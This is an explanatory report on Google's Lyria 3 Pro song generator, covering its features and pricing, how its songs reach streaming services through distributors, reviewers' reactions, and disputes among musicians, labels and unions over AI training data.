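# Lyria 3 Pro and the music industry: reactions to Google's song generator as AI tracks fill streaming services

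## What is Lyria 3 Pro, and how do songs reach streaming services?

Lyria 3 Pro is an artificial intelligence model from Google that makes songs, with singing and lyrics, from a written description. Google released it on 25 March 2026. The first model in the Lyria 3 family, released five weeks earlier, made 30-second clips. Lyria 3 Pro makes tracks of up to about three minutes, long enough for an ordinary single on Spotify or Apple Music.

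In February 2026, a coalition of musicians' representatives had already published an open letter against Suno, a start-up with a competing song generator. They accused it of flooding platforms with "AI slop", a disparaging term for AI output that people make in bulk with little care, Music Business Worldwide reported in *Google acquires AI music platform*. Songs made with a generator reach Spotify through other companies, which set their own rules.

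### From 30-second clips to full songs

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, unveiled the first Lyria model in November 2023 together with YouTube, which Google owns. They also introduced Dream Track, an experiment that made soundtracks for YouTube's short videos using AI clones of the voices of Charlie Puth, T-Pain and other singers. A later model, Lyria 2, powered a YouTube tool that turned dialogue into music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno*.

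On 18 February 2026, Google used Lyria 3 to add music generation to Gemini, its chatbot app. A user typed a description or uploaded a photo or video, and the app wrote lyrics and returned a 30-second track with cover art. In *A new way to express yourself*, Google product managers Yawili and Hamed Torres (2026) gave the example of a comic slow jam about a sock that finds its partner. They said the goal was not "a musical masterpiece" but a fun way for people to express themselves. Adults could use the feature without a subscription, in eight languages.

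Lyria 3 Pro changed both the length of songs and users' control over their structure. Pop songs tend to alternate verses, whose words change, with a repeated chorus, and many have an introduction and a bridge, a contrasting passage late in the song. Google explained in its launch announcement, *Lyria 3 Pro*, that users could now ask for each of these parts by name. According to Google's guide for developers, *Generate music with Lyria 3*, they could do so with tags that mark the verses and choruses in their own lyrics, or with timestamps that set what happens at which second. Google is vaguer about length in the guide than in the announcement, saying only that songs last "a couple of minutes" and that the prompt influences the exact duration.

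Its successor, Lyria 3.5, came out on 29 July 2026, at first only in Flow Music, Google's music-making tool for artists. Google (2026) said it had richer melodies, better lyrics, more expressive singing and easier control of tempo and duration. On 4 September Google brought it to all users of the Gemini app, with a choice of short or longer tracks (*Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini*, 2026). By then Google's developer documentation listed two models, the 30-second Lyria 3 Clip and Lyria 3.5 (Constantin, *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user*, 2026). In November Google DeepMind still described Lyria 3.5 as its most advanced music model. Lyria 3 Pro was therefore Google's newest song generator for only about four months, and reviews from the spring of 2026 are of a model that Google has since replaced.

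### Who could use it, and at what price

Google introduced Lyria 3 Pro through five channels, which served rather different people.

| Channel | What it is | Who got Lyria 3 Pro in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google's chatbot | Paying subscribers first |
| Google Vids | An app for making videos | Customers of Workspace, Google's office software, and subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra |
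| Vertex AI | A cloud service for businesses that build AI into their products | Businesses, as a public preview |
| Gemini API and Google AI Studio | A programming interface (API) and a website for trying out models | Developers |
| ProducerAI, later Flow Music | A music-making tool for artists | Free and paying users worldwide |

In the Gemini app, Lyria 3 Pro was available to consumers on the AI Pro and Ultra plans and to users on certain business and education plans. Google's *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro* (2026) does not list the cheaper AI Plus plan. People without a subscription could still make full songs with the model in ProducerAI. Gemini also has usage limits, and Google counts music among the features that use up a user's allowance faster. The AI Pro limit is four times the standard one.

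In May 2026, Google charged developers $0.08 for each full song from Lyria 3 Pro and $0.04 for each 30-second clip, with no free tier. Neither price had changed by August. A thousand full songs would cost $80, so price does little to stop anyone from generating music in bulk. Any real restraint has to come from usage limits or from the companies that distribute and stream the songs.

A lot of this output isn't meant for streaming services. *Build music generation into your apps with Lyria 3 models* (Gupta and Miyara, 2026) presents Artlist and Freepik, two suppliers of stock media, as customers. Google's *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model* includes a demonstration alarm clock app that wakes its owner with a new song about the weather and the day's appointments. Counts of generated songs, where companies publish them, are therefore a poor guide to how many songs people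 try to release.

### ProducerAI and Flow Music

ProducerAI, the channel closest to the music business, began outside Google. Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros first created Riffusion, an open-source hobby project that went viral in December 2022. Their company raised $4 million in October 2023 and took on the pop duo The Chainsmokers as advisers. In July 2025 it launched ProducerAI as Riffusion's successor, at first using the company's own model, Music Business Worldwide reported.

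Google announced on 24 February 2026 that ProducerAI was joining Google Labs, its home for experimental products. Roman (2026) said in *ProducerAI* that the tool now used a preview version of Lyria 3. In April, Google renamed the tool Google Flow Music, to match its video tool Flow, and added ways to replace or extend part of a track. For example, a user could request five variations of a guitar solo and keep the best, according to 9to5Google's *Google renames brand-new ProducerAI music editor to ‘Google Flow Music’*.

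Flow Music works differently from the API, even though the same model powers both. A developer who calls the API gets a finished song and cannot refine it with a second prompt, and Google warns that repeating the same prompt may give a different result. In Flow Music, the user talks to a software agent about the song and changes the melody, rhythm or lyrics piece by piece. This difference matters because the debate over AI music distinguishes fully AI-generated tracks, in which a model made the music and any vocals, from AI-assisted tracks, in which a person made part of the track. An unedited song from the API is fully AI-generated. If a musician sings over a backing track from Flow Music, the result is AI-assisted.

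On 6 May 2026, Google brought Flow Music to working artists through Believe, a music distributor, and TuneCore, Believe's service for artists who release their own music. Forsgren (2026), in *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists*, said that Lyria 3 Pro powered the tool and that a group of Believe and TuneCore artists would meet Google's product team every week. He also wrote that Google does not claim ownership of the original content people generate with it.

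### What Google has disclosed about the model

Google has described how Lyria 3 works only in outline. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), is a short fact sheet that also covers the later versions. It lists the method as latent diffusion.

Lyria 3 produces stereo sound at 44.1 kHz, or 44,100 values a second for each of two channels, which adds up to nearly 16 million values for a three-minute song. To reduce the amount of data it has to process, a latent diffusion model works on a much more compact version of the sound, known as latents. During training, the developers add random noise to the latents of existing recordings, and the model learns to remove it, guided by a written caption of each recording. To make a new song, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. A decoder then turns the cleaned latents into sound. The Batch's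 *Gemini's Music Generator* compares the process to the one that image generators use.

Before any of this, according to Google, Lyria 3 rewrites the prompt internally and plans a structure of introduction, verses, chorus and so on, which helps make the song coherent. The user does not see the rewritten prompt or the plan.

Google DeepMind says it trained Lyria 3 Pro on audio with captions at different levels of detail, after removing duplicates and filtering the recordings for quality and safety. The model card does not give the number of recordings, their sources, or the number of parameters (the adjustable values usually used to measure a model's size). It also does not explain what Google changed to extend songs from 30 seconds to three minutes. An outsider could not use this description to rebuild Lyria 3 Pro or check whether a given song was in the training set.

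Google says only that it and YouTube have "a right to use" the material under their terms of service, partner agreements and the law. Musicians are contesting that claim in court. The Batch reported that Google had licensed the data, but Google's wording does not establish that, and Music Business Worldwide notes that the company has never specified what music it used.

### From a prompt to Spotify

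One of the examples in Google's developer guide can serve to follow a song along the whole route. The prompt lays out one minute of music:

- A soft beat and the crackle of an old record fill the first ten seconds.
- An electric piano and a gentle voice then sing about a rainy morning until 0:30.
- A full band plays a hopeful chorus until 0:50.
- The piano closes the song alone.

The developer sends this text to Lyria 3 Pro through the API. Google's safety filters first check it and block requests for a particular artist's voice or for copyrighted lyrics. A prompt that merely names an artist can go through, but Google says the model treats the name as broad inspiration. The model then generates the song, and Google also uses filters to compare outputs with existing content. The developer pays eight cents and receives the lyrics and an MP3 file, or a WAV file on request. The audio contains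 SynthID, an inaudible watermark that Google's tools can recognise.

Until the user saves the file, Google controls nearly everything, including the price, the filters, the watermark and the terms of use. After that, its control is mostly contractual. Google bans uses that infringe other people's rights, but it does not forbid commercial use. Google Cloud's *Lyria 3* (2026) allows business customers to use the preview commercially and to pass its output to others.

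To put the song on Spotify, the user needs a distributor, a company such as TuneCore or RouteNote that delivers artists' recordings to streaming services. Suno's customers also use distributors. According to Suno's *Can I distribute my songs to Spotify, etc?*, subscribers may release their songs through any distributor, but songs made on the free plan are for non-commercial use only. Shulman (2026), in *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore*, lists Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube among the platforms where Believe's artists share their music.

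A distributor can reject the song. TuneCore accepts AI-generated music only if it comes from models trained on "fully licensed datasets". It presents Flow Music as its partner under this policy and gives its artists bonus credits for the tool, so songs from Flow Music appear to qualify. The reason is unclear, because Google has published little about the training data. TuneCore may know more than the public does, or it may count the permissions in YouTube's terms of service as a licence.

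Suno's experience shows how much power distributors have. In April 2026 Believe blocked songs from Suno's models. On 8 September the two companies announced a licensing agreement that will make songs from a new Suno model, made in partnership with the music industry, eligible for distribution through Believe and TuneCore, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026). The agreement does not make songs from Suno's older models eligible. To enforce such a rule, a distributor must also find out which model made a recording, and uploaders who used a forbidden model have a reason not to disclose it.

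If the distributor accepts the rainy-morning song, it sends the recording to the streaming services, and each service decides what to do with it. Once the song is in a service's catalogue, its audience depends heavily on recommendations, the tracks that the service's software or staff choose to show listeners who haven't searched for them. The service pays rights holders from a royalty pool, the money it sets aside for them in a given period and usually divides according to their share of all streams. Google has no say in how Spotify or Apple Music handles recommendations or payment. It does have a say at YouTube, because it owns that service as well as the model that made the song.

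## What did reviewers and commentators say at the launch?

Most coverage of Lyria 3 Pro in March 2026 was short news reports that repeated Google's announcement, sometimes with a sceptical remark. The harshest criticism had already appeared in February, when Google added Lyria 3, which generates 30-second tracks, to the Gemini app. The reviewers who described their own songs in most detail used Lyria 3 or Lyria 3.5 rather than Lyria 3 Pro.

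Critics used the word "slop" for several different complaints. Some thought the world had no need of another song generator, or that streaming services already held too many AI-generated tracks. Others found the songs generic, or thought that making them by typing a prompt devalued the work of musicians. One complaint can apply to a song without the others, since even an original song adds to an oversupply, and a generic song can harm streaming services only if someone uploads it.

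### Too many tools and too many tracks

The bluntest headline on Lyria 3 Pro was Engadget's *Google's Lyria 3 Pro can now generate AI music (slop)*, with the subheading "Yay?". Engadget gave Google credit for the finer control over song structure and for the watermark, but asked, "do we need yet another AI music-making tool?" In support, it wrote that people were uploading about 50,000 AI-generated tracks a day to Spotify, a figure it attributed only to "current estimates", and that Spotify had deleted 75 million such tracks the year before. A month earlier, *Google gives Gemini the ability to make AI-generated music* (Ross, 2026) had given a similar figure for Deezer, 60,000 a day.

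Even if the figures are correct, they don't answer Engadget's question, because they cover uploads made with any generator, while Google was offering Lyria 3 Pro largely to people who wanted music for a video or podcast. The need for a new tool also depends on how good the existing ones are. The Decoder's *Google launches AI music generator Lyria 3 Pro* counted only one other high-quality generator on the market, Suno, which was fighting record labels in court.

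The Verge's report, *Google Lyria 3 Pro makes longer AI songs* (O'Brien, 2026), was illustrated with Google's logo and the caption "Six times the slop". The caption, a joke about the new maximum length, survives in a repost under the same title by Lead Hacker Digital (2026). Longer songs do not mean more songs, though a full-length track is much easier to release as a single.

The fullest version of the oversupply argument came later and concerns Lyria 3.5. In September, iMagazine's *Fabryka muzycznego spamu. Google wpuszcza model Lyria 3.5 do aplikacji Gemini* (2026) called the model a "factory of musical spam" and a jingle machine rather than a tool for artists. The Polish technology magazine made two main points:

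- A composer cannot adjust single instruments or the mix in Gemini and gets a finished file, "welded" shut. The obvious use is therefore free background music for TikTok and YouTube Shorts.
- By opening the model to developers, Google was handing an industrial tool to people who already flood streaming services and use bots to collect royalties.

The complaint about editing is fair for the Gemini app and the API but not for Flow Music. iMagazine seems to have confused Flow Music with Google's video tool Flow, which it named as the place where Lyria 3.5 first appeared. The point about developers is weaker than it looks, because they had been able to buy full songs from Lyria 3 Pro since the spring. The change in September let people without a subscription make full songs in Gemini too.

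iMagazine was on firmer ground about Google's conflicting interests. The company adds to the supply of synthetic music, and it also owns YouTube Music, where it will have to pay for software to filter that supply. Engadget and The Verge did not make this point in March, although it applied equally to Lyria 3 Pro.

### Jobs and background music

Notebookcheck published Martin Filipov's *Google’s new music AI here to steal more jobs* on the day of the launch. Filipov gave no example of a lost job, but argued that companies could use Vertex AI and Google Vids to make soundtracks for marketing and games, and might then stop paying artists for jingles and background tracks. Filipov thought this could permanently change the value of stock music.

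He also saw Lyria 3 Pro as a break with older software because it can write a whole piece. Music programs such as FL Studio had used AI for several years to split a recording into its separate parts or to suggest chords, which helps someone who is already writing music. Filipov described the change as a shift from "helper" to "architect".

The music trade press identified the same market but was calmer about it. Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out Epidemic Sound* warned a company that supplies royalty-free music to video makers. Google had suggested using the model for "vlogs, podcasts or tutorial videos", and it was promoting the Vertex AI version to game studios and video platforms that need many soundtracks. Google's marketing supports this objection more than any other raised at the launch. The objection mainly concerns composers of production music, who get much less attention in the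 debate over AI than recording artists do.

Some details in Notebookcheck's report were wrong or exaggerated. The headline promised an album "with a few clicks", but the model makes one song at a time. Filipov also wrote that Google had trained the model on licensed data, which is more than Google had said.

Several outlets were neutral or positive about Lyria 3 Pro. Chrome Unboxed called its handling of song structure the most impressive part of the update and thought the longer tracks would suit videos, presentations "or even just personal listening". In India, Loudest's *Google Expands AI Music Capabilities With Lyria 3 Pro* described it as a more practical tool for artists and other creators. Even RouteNote, a distributor that has to deal with such songs, presented the release as ordinary product news in *Google doubles down on AI music creation with Lyria 3 Pro*. These outlets were reacting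 to the announced features, such as adding a bridge on request, which give little indication of how good the songs are.

### The studies that The News International cited

A Pakistani newspaper made the strongest claim about evidence. Under the headline The News International's *AI music tools surge as industry faces shift in creation*, a subheading announced that "new studies" showed AI music flooding streaming platforms and affecting artists' income. The paper cited five things, and most of them were not new:

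- **A listening test by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos.** The News International reported that listeners could not tell AI music from human music in 97% of tests. Bird & Bird's *Sound check the future of music*, from a law firm, dates the poll to 2025 and gives the 97% as a share of listeners, which is a different measure.
- **A survey of musicians by PRS for Music**, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Britain. The "nearly 80%" in the newspaper is the 79% in PRS for Music's *More creators now worried about AI music competing with human created music*, a measure of worry about competition. Complete Music Update (2026) covered the survey on 30 January, two months before the launch.
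- **A US fraud case.** Michael Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026, six days before the release of Lyria 3 Pro, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. The plea was news, but the indictment dated from 2024, according to The Washington Times (2026).
- **A forecast in Forbes** that AI would reshape licensing and royalties "by 2026". The News International gave neither a title nor a date. The wording suggests that the forecast was made before 2026 began.
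- **"Some academic research"** suggesting that AI still lacks the depth of human creativity. With no author, title or date, a reader cannot check it.

The only item that clearly dates from March was a guilty plea, not a study. Lyria 3 Pro had only just come out, so none of the five could have measured its effect. They also fit the subheading poorly. The listening test covers what people can hear, the survey covers what musicians fear, and neither counts tracks on streaming services. The fraud case does involve royalties that should have gone to other artists, but Smith got them by having fake accounts play his songs.

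### The value of songwriting

Critics were angrier in February, when they were writing about 30-second clips. The technology site The Register called Lyria 3's output "soulless, 30-second musical AI slop" and mocked the idea that typing a prompt is self-expression, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Google Puts an AI Music Studio Inside Gemini with Lyria 3*. Briefly's digest of the article, *Gemini will now generate musical slop for users*, shows that the site was also concerned that Google had made the model far easier to access than earlier versions by putting it in Gemini's ordinary tools menu.

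The longest argument of this kind was in The Next Web's *Google's new music tool, Lyria 3 is here* (2026), published the day after Lyria 3 came out. It argued that good songs come from what songwriters learn through mistakes, losses and years of contact with other musicians, and that a person who types a description skips all of this. It also said Google was encouraging "a devaluation of craft" by presenting the result as songwriting.

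The Next Web also argued that adequate music is often good enough for social media. Companies that can get it cheaply, the essay said, have less reason to hire a professional, and platforms that reward quick consumption have less need for professional work. The essay called this "obsolescence by trivialisation" and distinguished it from machines replacing musicians outright.

The first argument is about what people ought to value, so a better model would not refute it. A reader may also accept that songwriting takes years to learn and still see no harm in a joke song for a friend. The second is a prediction about demand for paid work. The Next Web gave no figures to support it, so it remained a plausible worry, similar to the one Notebookcheck would raise in March about jingles.

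The essay was also less hostile than its best-known phrases suggest. The Next Web thought Lyria 3 sounded like fun for casual use, and it blamed the public rather than big technology companies for confusing novelty with art. It even approved of the 30-second limit, which it believed kept Google out of deeper disputes over training data and imitation, though that approval does not apply to Lyria 3 Pro.

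Musicians' magazines questioned the training data more than the sound. MusicRadar's *A fun, unique way to express yourself* said that questions remained over the legality of Lyria 3. It also remarked that Google had described the model's purpose in "almost frivolous terms", referring to Google's statement that the goal was not a musical masterpiece. Gizmodo's *Google launches music generation model to make songs* interpreted the same statement as a polite warning that some of the songs would be bad. Google made that statement about Lyria 3, however. For Lyria 3 Pro, it promised a better understanding of composition and songs with "complex transitions", which gave reviewers a higher standard to judge it by.

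### What reviewers heard when they made songs

A few writers tried the tools themselves. Elton Jones asked for three 30-second songs in Tom's Guide's *I made 3 songs with Gemini’s Lyria 3* and got three quite different results.

Jones first asked for a grumbling hip-hop track about a snowstorm in New York, in the style of the 1980s or 1990s. He found the beat decent and the rapping so embarrassing that it became funny. He then uploaded a photo of himself with the wrestler Jake "The Snake" Roberts and asked for a celebratory rock song about their meeting. The lyrics were corny, but he played the song several times, grew to love it and thought it could pass for a real wrestler's entrance music. His third and most detailed prompt, which specified a tempo of 120 to 130 beats per minute, produced a respectable house track that he felt he had heard many times before in clubs and commercials.

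The most detailed prompt produced a generic song, and the song Jones loved was about a personal memory. Three clips are far too few to establish a pattern, but other favourable coverage also focused on personal uses. Tom's Guide's *I tried Gemini’s new Lyria 3 in-app AI song generator* describes a punk song made from a husband's to-do list and a pop song to encourage a son before a soccer game. These songs were made for one family, so their makers have little reason to send them to Spotify and would probably never have hired a professional songwriter to write them.

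Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Slop Machine Is Coming for Your Music* followed a short trial of ProducerAI in late February. About a minute after the writer requested "grungy rock music", the tool produced a song with a corny blues riff, basic drums and repetitive parts. The writer saw merit in doing things yourself, but did not object to technology in music, or even to AI where it is useful. One very short prompt is a weak test of a tool designed for repeated revision. It is also uncertain which model made the song, because the article said Google was still planning to add Lyria 3 to ProducerAI.

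Gizmodo's later review is harder to classify. Pearl (2026), in *Help! I Generated a Song With Google’s New Music Model*, tried Lyria 3.5 in Flow Music the day after the model's release. Pearl disliked the song in Google's demonstration, calling it "Taco Bell pop", meaning pleasant music that is not quite good enough for the radio. When Flow Music's chatbot asked what Pearl had been listening to, the answer was Black Midi, a British experimental rock band. Pearl expected the tool to avoid imitating a named band, so typed in a long description of the band's music, partly taken from Wikipedia. Flow Music treated the whole description as a prompt and made a song called "The Cartographer's Lung".

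The song sounded almost nothing like Black Midi. The lyrics included directions to turn "at the third spleen", and the singer mispronounced "cathedral". Pearl called it a very bad song but liked it anyway, because it was a reminder of the wild and unpredictable AI products of 2022. Google was presumably trying to remove that unpredictability. In the same review, Pearl complained that people now slip AI music into streaming services because it is safe and hard to notice.

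### Powell's case that few people will listen

The day after the launch, Aaron Ross Powell (2026), who writes on politics and culture, summed up Lyria 3 Pro as "competent at mediocrity" in *Who Is AI Music For?*. He found that the instruments sounded like instruments and the lyrics mostly made sense, and he thought a customer who heard one of the songs in a coffee shop probably wouldn't notice anything odd.

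His main example was ska punk, a mixture of punk rock and Jamaican ska. Asked for a ska punk song, Gemini will produce one that sounds right for the genre, like the music of an unnamed band at a party in a college film. It will not produce a song by Mustard Plug or the Suicide Machines, two bands with their own take on the style. Powell then argued from the ways people listen:

1. Some of the time, people want something new. The model cannot supply it, because it stays close to what is typical of a genre.
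2. At other times they want a song they have heard many times before. A generated song cannot be that song, however similar it sounds.
3. They may also want background music to ignore. A model can provide this, but human musicians have already recorded plenty, and their recordings can serve the other two purposes as well.

Powell concluded that not many people would willingly listen to much AI-generated music, unless models became dramatically better at producing novelty.

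The ska punk example doesn't separate what the model can do from what Google allows. A user who asks for a Mustard Plug song may get generic ska punk because Google treats an artist's name only as broad inspiration. Other generators can come closer to particular music. Constantin reported that a Munich court ruled against Suno on 31 July over works its models had memorised and outputs that infringed copyright. The ruling shows that such models can retain more than the average of a genre, though it does not directly concern Lyria, and copying an existing song is not the same as writing a good new one in a band's style.

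Pearl's song comes closest to a direct test, because describing the band without naming it avoids the rule about names. Lyria 3.5 did not capture Black Midi, so Powell was right on that point, but the result was too strange to be the "smeared average" he described. This is probably because a two-word prompt such as "ska punk" leaves nearly everything to the model, which falls back on the conventions of the genre, while a long and peculiar prompt pushes it away from those conventions. Pearl made only one song, with a later model, so this is a guess. The house track at Tom's Guide supports Powell, since it was generic despite its detailed prompt.

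Powell's account of listening poorly fits the songs that reviewers enjoyed most. Jones liked the wrestling song because he was so used to wrestling themes, and it was also about one of his favourite memories. A familiar style was enough for him, whereas Powell thought listeners needed the familiar song itself. Powell's three purposes fit a stranger choosing music on Spotify much better than they fit a person who has just made a song about their own life. This weakens the claim that AI music has hardly any audience, but it gives no reason to expect strangers to seek the songs out.

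Some strangers have sought out AI music, however. Bird & Bird noted that one AI-generated country song led Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart for three weeks in a row. That chart counts paid downloads, so these listeners chose to buy the song. Because few people still buy downloads, a fairly small group of fans can take a song to the top. Powell's prediction that not many people will listen to much AI music could still prove right even if a few songs become hits.

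Powell's word "willingly" matters, because AI-generated tracks could collect many plays and take work from composers even if he is right that hardly anyone goes looking for them. Someone who plays a Spotify mix in a café has not chosen each track and, by Powell's own account, would probably not notice a generated one. A company that needs thirty seconds of music for an advertisement may care more about the price than about whether anyone will love the tune.

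## Which musicians and music companies backed Google, and which objected?

Google had the support of a few well-known musicians when it released Lyria 3 Pro in March 2026, and of Believe, a large distributor, from May. The most direct objection came from independent artists, who had sued Google on 6 March over how it trained Lyria 3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026). The three major record companies (Universal, Sony and Warner) and the main musicians' unions appear to have made no public statement about Lyria 3 or Lyria 3 Pro. Their disputes were with Suno and its competitor Udio, or with each other.

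### The artists who worked with Google

Google named two musicians in its launch announcement. Yung Spielburg, a Grammy-winning producer, had used Lyria while composing and producing the score for *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a short film by Google DeepMind. François K, a DJ and producer, had used it "in an iterative process" to create a song that was still unreleased. Google did not give the song's title or say which parts came from the model.

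Google DeepMind says Spielburg used Lyria to go beyond what traditional instruments can do, which gave the score distinctive timbres. He seems to have wanted unusual sounds for a score he was writing himself, whereas a Gemini user gets a finished song. The film's makers also had help that customers do not get. According to Sundance Collab's *Yung Spielburg*, DeepMind researchers and experienced animators developed custom AI models for the film to transform art and music made by hand. The score is therefore a poor guide to what a subscriber can expect from Lyria 3 Pro.

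A month earlier, Roman had named Wyclef Jean, another Grammy winner, who used Lyria while developing his song "Back From Abu Dhabi". Jean took part in the Music AI Sandbox, a set of experimental tools that Google offers to professional musicians, songwriters and producers. Google says that what it learned from the Sandbox helped shape Lyria 3, so Jean probably used an earlier model. Google wrote only "Lyria" when describing what Jean, Spielburg and François K had used, so none of the three is clear evidence of a professional choosing Lyria 3 Pro.

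Google had already been seeking artists' advice. In YouTube's *Sounds of Tomorrow*, Lyor Cohen, the head of music at YouTube and Google, wrote that YouTube and Google DeepMind had run an "incubator" since 2023 to work out what AI could mean for artists and the industry. He acknowledged that they did not yet have all the answers.

It is harder to establish what the musicians themselves thought. Google quoted none of the three in its announcements and did not disclose whether it had paid them. Composers normally get a fee for a film score, so Spielburg probably did too, but the fee would have been for his music and not necessarily for his support. The closest thing to a musician's own account came from Forsgren, who was managing Flow Music for Google when he wrote that he and his bandmates had started it "to amplify our own creativity".

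### Believe as distributor and supplier

Believe's partnership with Google was a bigger endorsement, because it put Flow Music in front of many working artists. Believe operates in more than 50 countries and had revenue of over $1 billion in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Believe partners with Google to offer AI music creation tool Flow Music*. TuneCore shows artists a Flow Music banner on their dashboard when they log in. Artists who click it and create an account immediately receive the bonus credits. Believe and TuneCore also choose which artists meet Google's product team every week as "ambassadors".

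The two companies announced no financial terms. TuneCore calls the partnership "exclusive", but Believe works with other generators besides Flow Music. A week earlier, it had confirmed licensing agreements with Udio and ElevenLabs, another AI audio company. "Exclusive" may refer only to the offer of bonus credits.

Believe's founder and chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, had just said in Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks* that the company was automatically blocking songs made partly or wholly on what it called unlicensed "pirate studios", including Suno. He said Believe's detection software was 99% reliable and could identify the model behind a track. He told other distributors that they were creating "a litigation time bomb" by accepting such songs, and said "we should kill the illegal AI slop". He welcomed AI platforms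 that let users download their output, provided they had licences and paid artists fairly for training.

It is hard to tell whether Google meets that standard. Believe's arrangements with the different generators vary a good deal:

| Generator | Believe's position in 2026 | Announced terms for training on its artists' music |
|---|---|---|
| Suno's older models | Blocks their songs from April | No licence |
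| Udio and ElevenLabs | Licensing agreements, confirmed in April | Details not public |
| Flow Music with Lyria 3 Pro | Offers the tool to its artists from May | None |
| Suno's new model | Partnership from September | Artists who consent receive payment |

The last two rows show a contrast in what artists were promised. Believe (2026) announced that music from participating artists and labels would go into Suno's new models and that artists who consented would be compensated. Forsgren's announcement contained no such promise. He offered artists a tool and a chance to influence it, and repeated Google's usual statement that it had a right to use the training material. If the independent artists win their case against Google, Believe will have promoted the kind of service it blocks.

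A distributor that also supplies a generator has mixed incentives, because it decides which AI songs to accept and gains if the generator it promotes is approved. It also makes money from artists who release music, so a tool that helps them finish more songs should bring it more business, even if few people play them. These incentives don't prove that Believe applied its policy unfairly, but they make the policy weak independent assurance about Lyria's training data.

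Artists also benefit from the arrangement, since TuneCore is unlikely to reject songs made with a tool it promotes. Neowin's *Google is trying to get young artists to use more AI* highlighted what Google gains. Believe scouts and develops new talent, so the partnership lets Google reach new musicians while they are still deciding how to work.

RouteNote, another distributor, was more guarded. In its report on Lyria 3 Pro, it wrote that questions remained over whether Google had trained the model on copyrighted material. It expected longer songs to bring more AI-generated content, which would raise "more questions over competition, rights, and ownership". RouteNote did not oppose the model, nor did it say whether it would accept songs made with it. The article ended with an invitation to distribute music through RouteNote's own service.

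### What labels, unions and campaigners said

The major labels have said nothing about Lyria, though they have said a lot about other generators. Universal and Warner have settled lawsuits against Udio and licensed music to it, and Warner has done the same with Suno. Universal was still suing Suno in September. Sony had settled with neither company, and Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that Sony filed a second case in New York after the court refused to let it expand the first.

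The labels' silence does not mean they approve. They license their catalogues to YouTube and earn money from it, which gives them a reason to settle any disagreement with Google in private. Google also cites "partner agreements" among its grounds for using the training material, and some of those agreements could be with the labels. Both explanations are guesses while the contracts remain secret.

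Musicians' organisations spoke mainly about AI music in general:

- **The American Federation of Musicians (AFM)**, a union with 70,000 members in the United States and Canada, began a campaign in October for "consent, credit, and compensation" when AI companies use musicians' work. In American Federation of Musicians' *Human Made Human Paid*, the union names Suno and Udio as the companies that received its members' recordings, and it says it is not fighting technology as such.
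- **United Musicians and Allied Workers**, a group that campaigns for better pay from streaming, called for the whole industry to protect and properly pay human labour. United Musicians and Allied Workers' *UMAW's Statement on Gen AI Music and Streaming Platforms* defines generative AI music as the work of systems trained without consent. Whether Lyria fits that definition is what Google and the independent artists disagree about.
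- **A global coalition of artists' groups** demanded in June that nobody pressure musicians into AI deals. It wanted the future of music to be "built with artists, songwriters and their representatives, not imposed on them", as Houghton (2026), in *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals*, reported.

There appears to be no public statement on Lyria 3 or Lyria 3 Pro from Britain's Musicians' Union; the Ivors Academy, which represents British songwriters and composers; the Human Artistry Campaign, an alliance of creative-industry groups; or Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI executive who campaigns against training on unlicensed work. They should not be counted among the critics of Lyria 3, although all four have argued for consent and payment in other debates about AI and could reasonably be expected to object to a model trained without permission.

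The coalition's demand sounds much like Google's language. Six weeks earlier, Forsgren had written that "the people who live and breathe" music would build its future technology. But Google was inviting artists to test a product and suggest improvements. The coalition wanted artists to be able to refuse a deal, and a weekly feedback meeting doesn't let them do that.

### Session musicians against their labels

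Much of the disagreement arises because several people can have a stake in a single recording. A label usually owns the copyright, a session guitarist gets whatever the contract provides, and the singer has a claim to their own name and voice. When a label licenses its catalogue to an AI company, the label is paid first. Independent artists on TuneCore are often in a better position, because those who own their recordings can decide whether to license them and collect the payment.

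The AFM sued Universal and Warner over their AI deals on 5 June 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music asks court to dismiss US musicians’ lawsuit*, the union wanted its members to receive a share of the licensing income and of the money the labels had received for settling their lawsuits. It was not trying to stop the deals.

The case depends on Article 21(a) of the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, the union's collective contract with the record companies. The clause applies when a label puts a recording to a "new use", a purpose that the contract does not cover. The label must then pay the musicians what they would have earned if they had made the recording for that purpose, under the union agreement for that kind of work. If a label put an old recording in a film, for example, it would pay the union's film rate. The label must also tell the union which recording it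 has licensed, to whom and for what.

In its *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), the American Federation of Musicians argues that training a generator is a new use of recordings, and that the labels have neither paid for that use nor supplied information about it. The union believes the labels' licensing deals cover thousands of its members' recordings, but it cannot list them without the labels' help. It also quotes the labels' warning, made when they sued Suno and Udio in 2024, that masses of AI-generated sounds would "substantially dilute the royalty pools paid out to artists". The union alleges that the labels then sold licences to the same companies and kept the proceeds.

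Universal argues that the clause sets no rate of its own but borrows one from another union agreement, and that no agreement for AI exists. Its lawyers concluded that Universal therefore owes the musicians nothing under the clause, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit*. Warner added that music platforms like Suno and Udio did not exist when the parties signed the contract in March 2023. It described the lawsuit as an attempt to gain an advantage in negotiations for the next contract, which were already under way.

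Both sides therefore agree that the contract does not cover AI training. The union argues that this makes training a new use that requires payment, while the labels say it means they owe nothing yet.

The union's claim for money looks like the weaker part of its case. At a hearing on 21 July, its lawyer conceded that neither the contract nor any other union agreement sets a rate for AI. The union has since argued that the contract's rules on sampling, the reuse of part of a recording in a new song, could be used to set one. It also pointed out that AI-generated songs may end up in films or on streaming services, where rates already exist. It is also hard to say whether a generated song counts as a use of the recordings in its training data.

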